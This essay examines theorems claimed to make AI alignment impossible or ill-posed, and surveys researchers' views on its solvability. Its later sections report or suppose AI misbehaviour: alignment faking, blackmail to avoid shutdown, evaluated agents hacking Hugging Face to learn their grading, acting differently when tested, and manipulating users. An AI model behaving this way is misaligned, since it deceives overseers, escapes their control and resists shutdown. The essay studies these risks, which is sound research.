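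*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. Unpredictable behaviour can still be safe in a particular respect. For example, few people can predict the next move of a strong chess program, but its programmers can prove that the move will be legal.

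### Programs that come with a proof

The main reply to all these arguments is that Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that decides whether any given program is safe, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe. For example, if displaying the digit 0 is harmless, a program that ignores its input, displays a 0 and stops is safe on every input. The program is useless, but it shows that proofs of safety are possible. Engineers can therefore restrict themselves to building programs they know how to prove safe.

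*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) develops this reply. Suppose someone has written a function J that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input, and knows at least one acceptable output for every input. They can then add a filter to any AI model that always finishes running. The filter passes on the model's answer if J accepts it and otherwise substitutes the known acceptable answer. Every output then satisfies J, and the proof doesn't depend on how the model works.

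The model must always finish, because J cannot assess an answer that never arrives. A chatbot that stops after a fixed number of words meets this condition, but an agent that calls the chatbot in a loop may not. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a utility function that falls over time, but this works only if the system pursues that function, which is part of what needs proving.

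They also say that alignment becomes decidable once a system always halts. This is true in their example, where every input has the same fixed length, because a checker can try all the inputs, though there are about 10^2,408 possible messages of 1,000 8-bit characters. If inputs can be any length, halting is not enough. Suppose a program receives a number n, runs some machine M for n steps, and does harm if and only if M has halted by then. This program always finishes, but it is safe on every input exactly when M never halts, so no algorithm can decide the safety of all such programs.

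The filter avoids searching all the inputs, but its guarantee is only as good as the judge J, and Melo and colleagues say that defining J is the main difficulty in practice. A judge that looks at one output at a time could miss harm that results from many outputs together. Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification has worked only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. The reply refutes the claim that undecidability makes safe AI impossible, but it does not show that anyone can prove a powerful and useful AI system safe.

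### Finite computers and self-modifying programs

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives two answers to the objection that real computers have finite memory, whereas the halting problem concerns machines with an endless tape. First, an exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but in the worst case the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input's length. Second, the question is undecidable for all finite systems taken together.

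The second answer uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether any given first-order formula is true in every finite structure. The proof adapts Turing's solution of the decision problem. It gives each machine a formula describing a finite run that ends in a halt, so some finite structure satisfies the formula exactly when the machine halts. The formula's negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm that decided truth in all finite structures would solve the halting problem.

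Both answers are correct about universal checking, but engineers only have to check the hardware they use. Some claims about computers of every size can also be proved, such as the one about the program that displays 0. PSPACE-hardness describes the worst cases, which a designer can try to avoid.

Gumbau Mezquita also says that some cases have no sub-exponential procedure if P differs from PSPACE. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and some running times, such as those of the new 3-SAT algorithms, lie between polynomial and exponential.

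The argument needs to cover every finite configuration because a self-improving AI might turn itself into any of them. A further theorem in the paper therefore deals with self-modification. It considers an update rule that takes any program and returns a modified one, under these assumptions:

- The effect of an update depends only on what the old program computes.
- A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and is still unsafe after an update.
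- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Keeping the same safety status through an update is then a property of a program's behavior, and only some programs have it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has this property.

Gumbau Mezquita infers that a system's safety can be certified permanently only if the system has stopped changing what it does. A counterexample shows that this does not follow. Call a program safe if it answers every question with a number other than 1, and let each update add 1 to every answer. This rule satisfies all the assumptions, since it turns the safe program that always answers 0 into one that always answers 1, which is unsafe. But if the first version always answers 2, later versions answer 3, 4, 5 and so on. This system never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will always be safe.

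The theorem also does not cover a rule that accepts an update only with a valid proof that the new version is safe, because such a rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita objects that requiring proofs would block safe updates whose proofs are too complex. Blocking those updates would make the system less capable, but not less safe.

The paper also argues that using one AI to supervise another only moves the problem, because a supervisor able to represent everything a general AI might do must be just as general. A supervisor that only checks proofs is an exception. For example, the program that checked OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is far simpler than the model that found it.

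### Checking a system for rare failures

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims five independent mathematical proofs that safe, highly capable AI is impossible. The soundest concerns the difficulty of verifying that a system is safe. It uses a system that receives values for m true-or-false variables and acts safely exactly when those values make a given logical formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of values. Deciding whether it is true for all of them is coNP-complete, so a fast general method exists only if P equals NP. Allowing a small error rate does not help if the rate is below 1 in 2^m, because a single unsafe combination exceeds it.

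The proof does not support Yao's claim that a realistic limit of one error in a billion is in this intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. One in a billion is below 1 in 2^m only if m is at most 29, and a computer can try all 537 million combinations of values for 29 variables. For larger formulas, the proof applies only to much stricter limits.

Random testing can estimate an error rate if the rate is not too small. If a system fails on one input in 1,000, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 random tests. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion with the same confidence takes about 3 billion tests, which is a lot of computation but feasible. Even that rate may be too high, since Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would then fail about once every 11.6 days.

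Yao has a better argument against relying on random tests: a capable system with the wrong aims would look for the unusual cases they miss. This is a good reason to distrust an average error rate, but it concerns how AI systems might behave, and the theorem does not strengthen it.

Another of the five proofs concerns the possible settings of a neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Yao claims that the safe settings have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume, so training would almost never find one. The proof gives each network a safety margin that changes continuously with the parameters, and calls the network safe if the margin is at least ε. If a network's margin is larger than ε, all networks with nearly the same parameters are safe too. Their settings fill a small ball, which has volume, so the proof fails if even one network has a margin larger than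 ε.

Yao also ran an experiment whose result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the safe settings have no volume. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 1 per cent. Random choice would almost never find a member of a set with no volume. Two other claims, that training paths miss the safe settings and that no finite amount of data can guarantee safety, rest on the same assumption, so they have lost their support.

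Yao is right that learning about a one-in-a-million disaster from independent real-world examples takes millions of examples. But engineers also learn about disasters from simulations, physical theory and near misses.

### How much communication agreement takes

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. N participants, some human and some AI, face M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states of the world, and a function gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The participants have different prior beliefs and exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates of the value differ by at most ε for every task. The paper deliberately makes agreement easier by assuming that everyone wants to agree and, at first, that everyone has unlimited computing power.

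For one person, one AI system and one task, Nayebi proves that the number of messages needed is at most proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states of the task. This bound can be enormous, since a task that depends on 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states, but a better procedure might need far fewer messages.

The lower bound applies to every procedure, and its proof is a counting argument. With t bits, one participant can send at most 2^t different messages about a number that only they know. For the function in the proof, the chance that the two participants agree is at most 2ε × 2^t. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, this chance must be at least 0.9, so 2^t must be at least 45 and t must be at least 6.

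The lower bound grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so Nayebi is right that nobody can efficiently reach agreement on exponentially many unrelated tasks. But a million tasks at 6 bits each come to less than a megabyte. Real tasks also overlap, so agreement on one can help with others.

Nayebi also states that the lower bound grows with N², but this step looks wrong. The proof adds up the communication required for every pair of participants separately, although one message can help many pairs. The participants in the proof need the sum of their private numbers, which they can get by passing a running total along a line and then passing the result back. This takes about 2N short messages.

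When the participants have limited computing power, the time Nayebi's procedure may need grows exponentially with D, but this is another upper bound and can be extremely loose. In one example, the formula gives more than 10^(26 billion) steps for a task with only one possible state, even though both participants can look up that state's value and agree without exchanging any messages.

Nayebi uses the results mainly to advise designers to limit the number of tasks and states over which they want alignment, and to prefer AI systems whose prior beliefs are close to people's. Training on human writing may help bring those beliefs closer.

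### Dependence on refuted hypotheses

None of these arguments uses the hardness hypotheses that AI systems refuted in October 2026. Rice's theorem, Trakhtenbrot's theorem and Nayebi's lower bound need no hardness hypothesis. Yao's result about formulas needs P to differ from NP to imply that checking is slow, and Gumbau Mezquita's result about fixed finite systems needs P to differ from PSPACE. Nobody has refuted either assumption.

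Yao also claims that checking some systems takes at least exponential time, assuming that certain cryptographic functions, whose outputs look random, take exponential time to tell apart from truly random ones. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not disprove this assumption, but it weakens the case for any exponential bound supported mainly by the fact that nobody has found a faster method.

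### What behaviour reveals about values

The arguments so far assume that someone can specify what counts as safe or good. One alternative is to let an AI system infer people's values from their behaviour. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine those values.

They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. Someone who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. At least three extreme explanations fit any behaviour whatsoever:

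- The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do.
- The person has the opposite wants and always chooses the worst way to satisfy them.
- The person wants nothing and acts by reflex.

More observations do not help, because all three explanations fit every possible observation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, does not help either. A program that reproduces the person's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become any of the three, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. The true explanation is probably more complex, since it has to describe human biases.

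The theorem shows that to learn people's values, an AI system needs some assumptions about when people act rationally, and that it cannot get these from behaviour alone. People use such assumptions all the time, for instance when they take an expression of regret as a sign that someone made a mistake. The theorem does not show that an AI system cannot learn people's values, but it is still an open question how many assumptions the system would need and how accurate they would have to be.

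Peter Eckersley argued that some values cannot be written as a single objective, using theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. A simplified example starts with a million people whose welfare is 100 each. Adding a million people with welfare 10 harms nobody and creates lives worth living, so the result seems no worse. Giving all two million people a welfare of 60 instead seems better, since it is more equal and raises the total from 110 million to 120 million. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than the original million. Most people reject this conclusion, but anyone who ranks outcomes consistently can avoid it only by rejecting one of the two steps.

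Eckersley concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use an objective that ranks every outcome. He suggested a partial ranking, or spreading probability over several rankings. In the example, each consistent ranking violates at least one of three intuitions: that adding good lives is no worse, that more equality with a higher total is better, and that the vast population is not better. If probability is spread over these rankings, the three intuitions' chances of being violated add up to at least 1, so at least one intuition has at least a one-in-three chance of being violated.

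These theorems are sound, but they apply equally to a human government that tries to rank all possible populations. An AI system that books flights or writes software never has to make such a ranking. Even for more important decisions, the theorems show only that a complete ranking must violate some intuition, and the violation may never affect a decision the system makes.

### Yampolskiy's claim of uncontrollability

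Yampolskiy makes the broadest claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He draws on evidence from many fields and points out that nobody has proved that full control is possible. In one argument, he imagines giving an AI system the order "Disobey!" The system cannot simply follow this order, because obeying it would mean disobeying, and disobeying it would mean doing what it was told.

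This shows that no system can obey every conceivable order, but neither can people. An employer who wants staff to follow instructions does not need them to follow contradictory ones. The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled is a good reason for caution but not evidence of an impossibility theorem. Melo and colleagues mention Yampolskiy's work on control alongside other undecidability results, and their reply also applies to it, because designers can choose which system to build.

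Yampolskiy's case is stronger as a collection of separate difficulties in specifying, predicting and checking what an AI system does. But even many theorems that rule out perfect guarantees do not prove that adequate safety is impossible. Such a proof would have to define a tolerable level of risk and show that no useful system can meet it, and none of these results does that.

### Perfect guarantees and adequate safety

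| Argument | What is proved about perfect or universal guarantees | What is claimed about adequate safety | Whether the claim follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | No algorithm sorts all programs into harmful and harmless ones | Nobody can contain a superintelligence | No, because a cautious test may block some harmless actions |
| Gumbau Mezquita | For some update rules, no algorithm decides for every program whether an update preserves its safety status | Only systems that have stopped changing can have their safety certified permanently | No, because some changing systems have simple safety proofs |
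| Yao, on checking | If P differs from NP, no fast method can check every system for perfect safety | Nobody can feasibly check for an error rate of one in a billion | No, because the proof covers this rate only for small formulas |
| Yao, on measure zero | Nothing, because the proof fails | Training almost never finds a safe network | No |
| Nayebi | The communication needed for some sets of unrelated tasks grows in proportion to their number | High-confidence alignment on complex tasks may be impractical | Only for enormous numbers of unrelated tasks |
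| Armstrong and Mindermann | Behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants | Learning values requires assumptions about human rationality | Yes, but modest assumptions may be enough |
| Eckersley | No complete ranking of populations satisfies certain common intuitions | High-stakes AI systems should not use a complete ranking | Only if the violated intuitions affect real decisions |
| Yampolskiy | No system can obey every conceivable order | Nobody can fully control advanced AI | Only if full control includes obeying contradictory orders |

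## Whether alignment itself may be unsolvable or badly posed

The impossibility theorems do not rule out AI systems that are safe enough without being guaranteed safe. It is still a matter of opinion whether anyone can build such systems with abilities far beyond people's. Many of the best-informed people work for companies that build AI, so their employers have a stake in the answer.

### What AI companies and researchers believe

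*Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) says that the difficulty of making advanced AI safe could lie anywhere "from very easy to impossible". It describes three scenarios without giving probabilities. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, success takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic one, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" because people cannot control a system that is broadly more intelligent than they are. Anthropic said that in the pessimistic scenario it would try to show that safety techniques do not work, so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

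In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, it is "simply an empirical fact" that people cannot control, or dictate values to, a system broadly more intellectually capable than they are. That claim would rest on evidence, like the conservation of energy, rather than on proof, like a theorem about ruler and compass. Physicists had measurements like Joule's, but nobody has yet had such a system to test. Anthropic expected the failure of its techniques to be a key sign that the problem is insoluble. That failure would be strong evidence only if the techniques would probably have worked on a soluble problem. Early success would also be weak evidence that the problem is soluble because, as Anthropic warned, the worst scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists.

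Two Anthropic researchers have since described the problem as hard but probably solvable. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger used Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP as reference points. Hubinger thought it still very possible that alignment was as hard as the Apollo programme, and was "somewhat skeptical" that it was as hard as P versus NP. His main worry was training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Such training rewards acquiring money and influence, and a model might pretend to share its trainers' aims to keep its own. In early 2024 he had estimated a 20 to 25 per cent chance that this training would cause a catastrophic problem, but he was not estimating whether a solution exists.

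Jan Leike was more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), which said that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Simple changes to training had reduced one group of harmful behaviours, including blackmail to avoid being shut down, to essentially zero in tests. Leike still considered the alignment of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) unsolved. He proposed first building a model that matches human experts at alignment research and that people can trust to do it. He argued that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, this model could too. That argument gives no reason to think a solution exists. A reader also objected that closely related models would share the same errors of judgement, whereas human researchers make different mistakes and can correct one another.

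Other statements from 2026 focus on time. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train, inspect and hold back their models, so it has no fixed probability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection matters because a slower pace helps people solve alignment only if it has a solution. If it has none, the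 extra time is useful only for discovering this and deciding not to build the system.

None of these people gives separate probabilities for alignment being impossible and for people failing to solve it in time. The nearest figure is the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, that international coordination and heavy investment could reduce existential risk from misaligned AI to 7 per cent. The chance that alignment is impossible could be higher than that, because a well-coordinated world could refuse to build AI that it could not align. It could also be much lower, since people may fail to solve a solvable problem.

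### Proposals to change the question

Some critics think researchers have chosen the wrong target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training favours answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers usually describe this as matching human preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are not a coherent target because they change over time, depend on context and on other people, and do not always rank every pair of options. If an addiction changes someone's preferences, for example, deciding whether an AI system should serve the old ones or the new ones takes a further moral judgement.

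Letting the target vary with the user's instructions creates another problem. If a system receives a reward R(s, c) for being in state s under instruction c, and tries to maximise the total over time, it has a reason to manipulate the user into giving instructions that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing the system to have no preference between futures with different sequences of instructions, so that it gains nothing by changing the instructions. They concede that nobody knows how to do this at scale.

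A theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955 seems to support adding up people's preferences when an AI system serves many people. Suppose that the system and all the people obey the axioms of expected utility theory and share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ. This conclusion depends on the premises, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rational agents have to obey the axioms.

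They propose aligning each system with the norms of its role instead. For instance, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, respects the user's values and refuses to harm others. On this view, people who compare a model's answers are mostly judging whether the answers are helpful or harmless, not reporting what they want for themselves. This explains how the training can work even if preferences are the wrong target, and why it looked like preference matching. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) builds on the argument and adds that the training data records people's judgements at one moment, while people and the world keep changing.

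The proposal does well on the test for a dissolved question, but it dissolves only the question of whose preferences to match. A model could still pretend to follow its trainers' norms, which would be as dangerous as pretending to share their preferences.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) question whether there is a single set of human values. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they had enough time and information. They suspect that it is independent of the rest of AI safety, much as the parallel postulate is independent of Euclid's other axioms. The comparison is loose, because nobody has reduced AI safety to axioms. Their better argument is that many moral disagreements persist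 despite education and long debate.

Leibo and colleagues would replace the question "How do we align AI with human values?" with "How can we live together?" They favour many specialised AI systems, governed by several overlapping authorities. Communities would shape the norms of the systems they use. A mildly offensive joke, for example, might be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from technical support.

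They treat power-seeking AI as part of a more general danger, that one person, system or coalition gains overwhelming power. Removing the drive for power from every AI system may be intractable, so they would rely more on institutions that monitor and punish abuses. But they also expect the companies that supply the underlying models to maintain "fundamental safety guardrails". If those guardrails depend on how the model behaves, the companies still have to solve part of the original problem.

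In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe guaranteeing that superintelligent AI will share human values as a "fuzzy and unrealistic goal". They would rely less on alignment and more on limiting what AI systems can do. They doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and think a system's power matters more. Companies could limit that power with audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system that took instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

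### The danger under other names

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answers the claim that superintelligence is ill-defined in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It cites a 2017 parody that "proves" no machine can be larger than a human, because "larger" could refer to height, weight or volume. The ambiguity matters when comparing a person with a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person by any sensible measure. An AI system could be ahead of people by a similar margin. This is a good answer to the charge that "superintelligence" is meaningless, but it does not show that anyone can build such a system.

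The danger may not depend on superintelligence either. A reader of Newport's *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* (2026) pointed out that large swarms of fast AI agents could cause immense harm without being superintelligent.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements removed the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that waiting for certainty can be disastrous, as it was in the first weeks of COVID-19. A 2 per cent chance that a disaster is already bound to happen carries the same expected harm as a disaster that will happen at random with probability 2 per cent. The main difference is that research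 is more valuable in the first case, because it can show whether the disaster is coming. A risk should therefore be studied, rather than discounted, when it is speculative.

In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models. They still expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment, and they note that the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were far from able to cause serious harm. But they also write that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, so their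 approach may make the task easier but replaces one unsolved problem with another.

### Which earlier problem alignment resembles

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for inferring that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. Any single analogy for alignment is open to a similar objection, because people use the word "alignment" for several different tasks. The probability that alignment is impossible depends on which task they mean.

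| Task | Closest earlier case | Probability of impossibility |
|---|---|---|
| One procedure that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe | The halting problem | 1 |
| Learning what people want from their behaviour alone | Trisecting an angle with an unmarked ruler | 1, but other evidence may make it possible |
| Adequate behaviour from one AI system whose work people can check | Powered flight | Near 0 |
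| Adequate behaviour from one AI system far more capable than people | Powered flight, if the builders could not examine the results of their tests | Uncertain |
| Agreement with "human values", left undefined | An ill-posed question | None until someone defines the goal |

The comparison with flight fits current models fairly well, because alignment researchers have improved them much as the Wright brothers improved their gliders, one test at a time. A reader commenting on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* adds that today's AI systems are not the ruthless optimisers that older pessimistic accounts predicted. This is evidence against those accounts, but it comes mostly from systems that people can still understand. Hubinger worries mainly about a kind of training that companies had barely begun when he wrote.

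The comparison fails for much more capable systems. AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently, whereas a wing produces the same lift whether or not anyone is measuring it. The Wrights could also see when a glider crashed, but people may be unable to tell whether a very capable system has done what they wanted. Hubinger therefore expects developers will eventually need a training method they can trust without being able to check the result.

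If developers could judge a system only by its behaviour, they would be like a geometer trying to trisect an angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler. Interpretability research, which examines the calculations inside a model, might add the marks that make the task possible. Hubinger argues that a more capable model may get better at acting aligned during a test, but that it is not clear it will get better at keeping the pretence out of its internal calculations. Whether interpretability will be good enough is an empirical question.

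There is no good basis for a precise probability that getting adequate behaviour from a system far more capable than people is impossible. A figure near 1 is hard to defend because no theorem or established law rules it out, but zero is too low because nobody has done it.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. If nobody has solved the problem by July 2027, that will be only weak evidence that it is impossible, because many solvable problems take longer than four years.

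Suppose that the effort needed, if a solution exists, has a log-uniform prior over six tenfold steps, and that researchers can complete three of them before the deadline. The table tries two values for the chance that no solution exists:

| Chance that no solution exists | Success by the deadline | Share of failures due to impossibility | Success with one more tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5% | 10% | 63% |
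| 20% | 40% | 33% | 53% |

On these assumptions, most failures come from running out of time, even if there is a 20 per cent chance that alignment is impossible. Another tenfold increase in effort adds about 16 percentage points to the chance of success in the first case and 13 in the second, so the value of extra effort depends little on which figure is right. But a modest delay would provide ten times the effort only if research also became much faster, which Leike hopes automated researchers will make possible.
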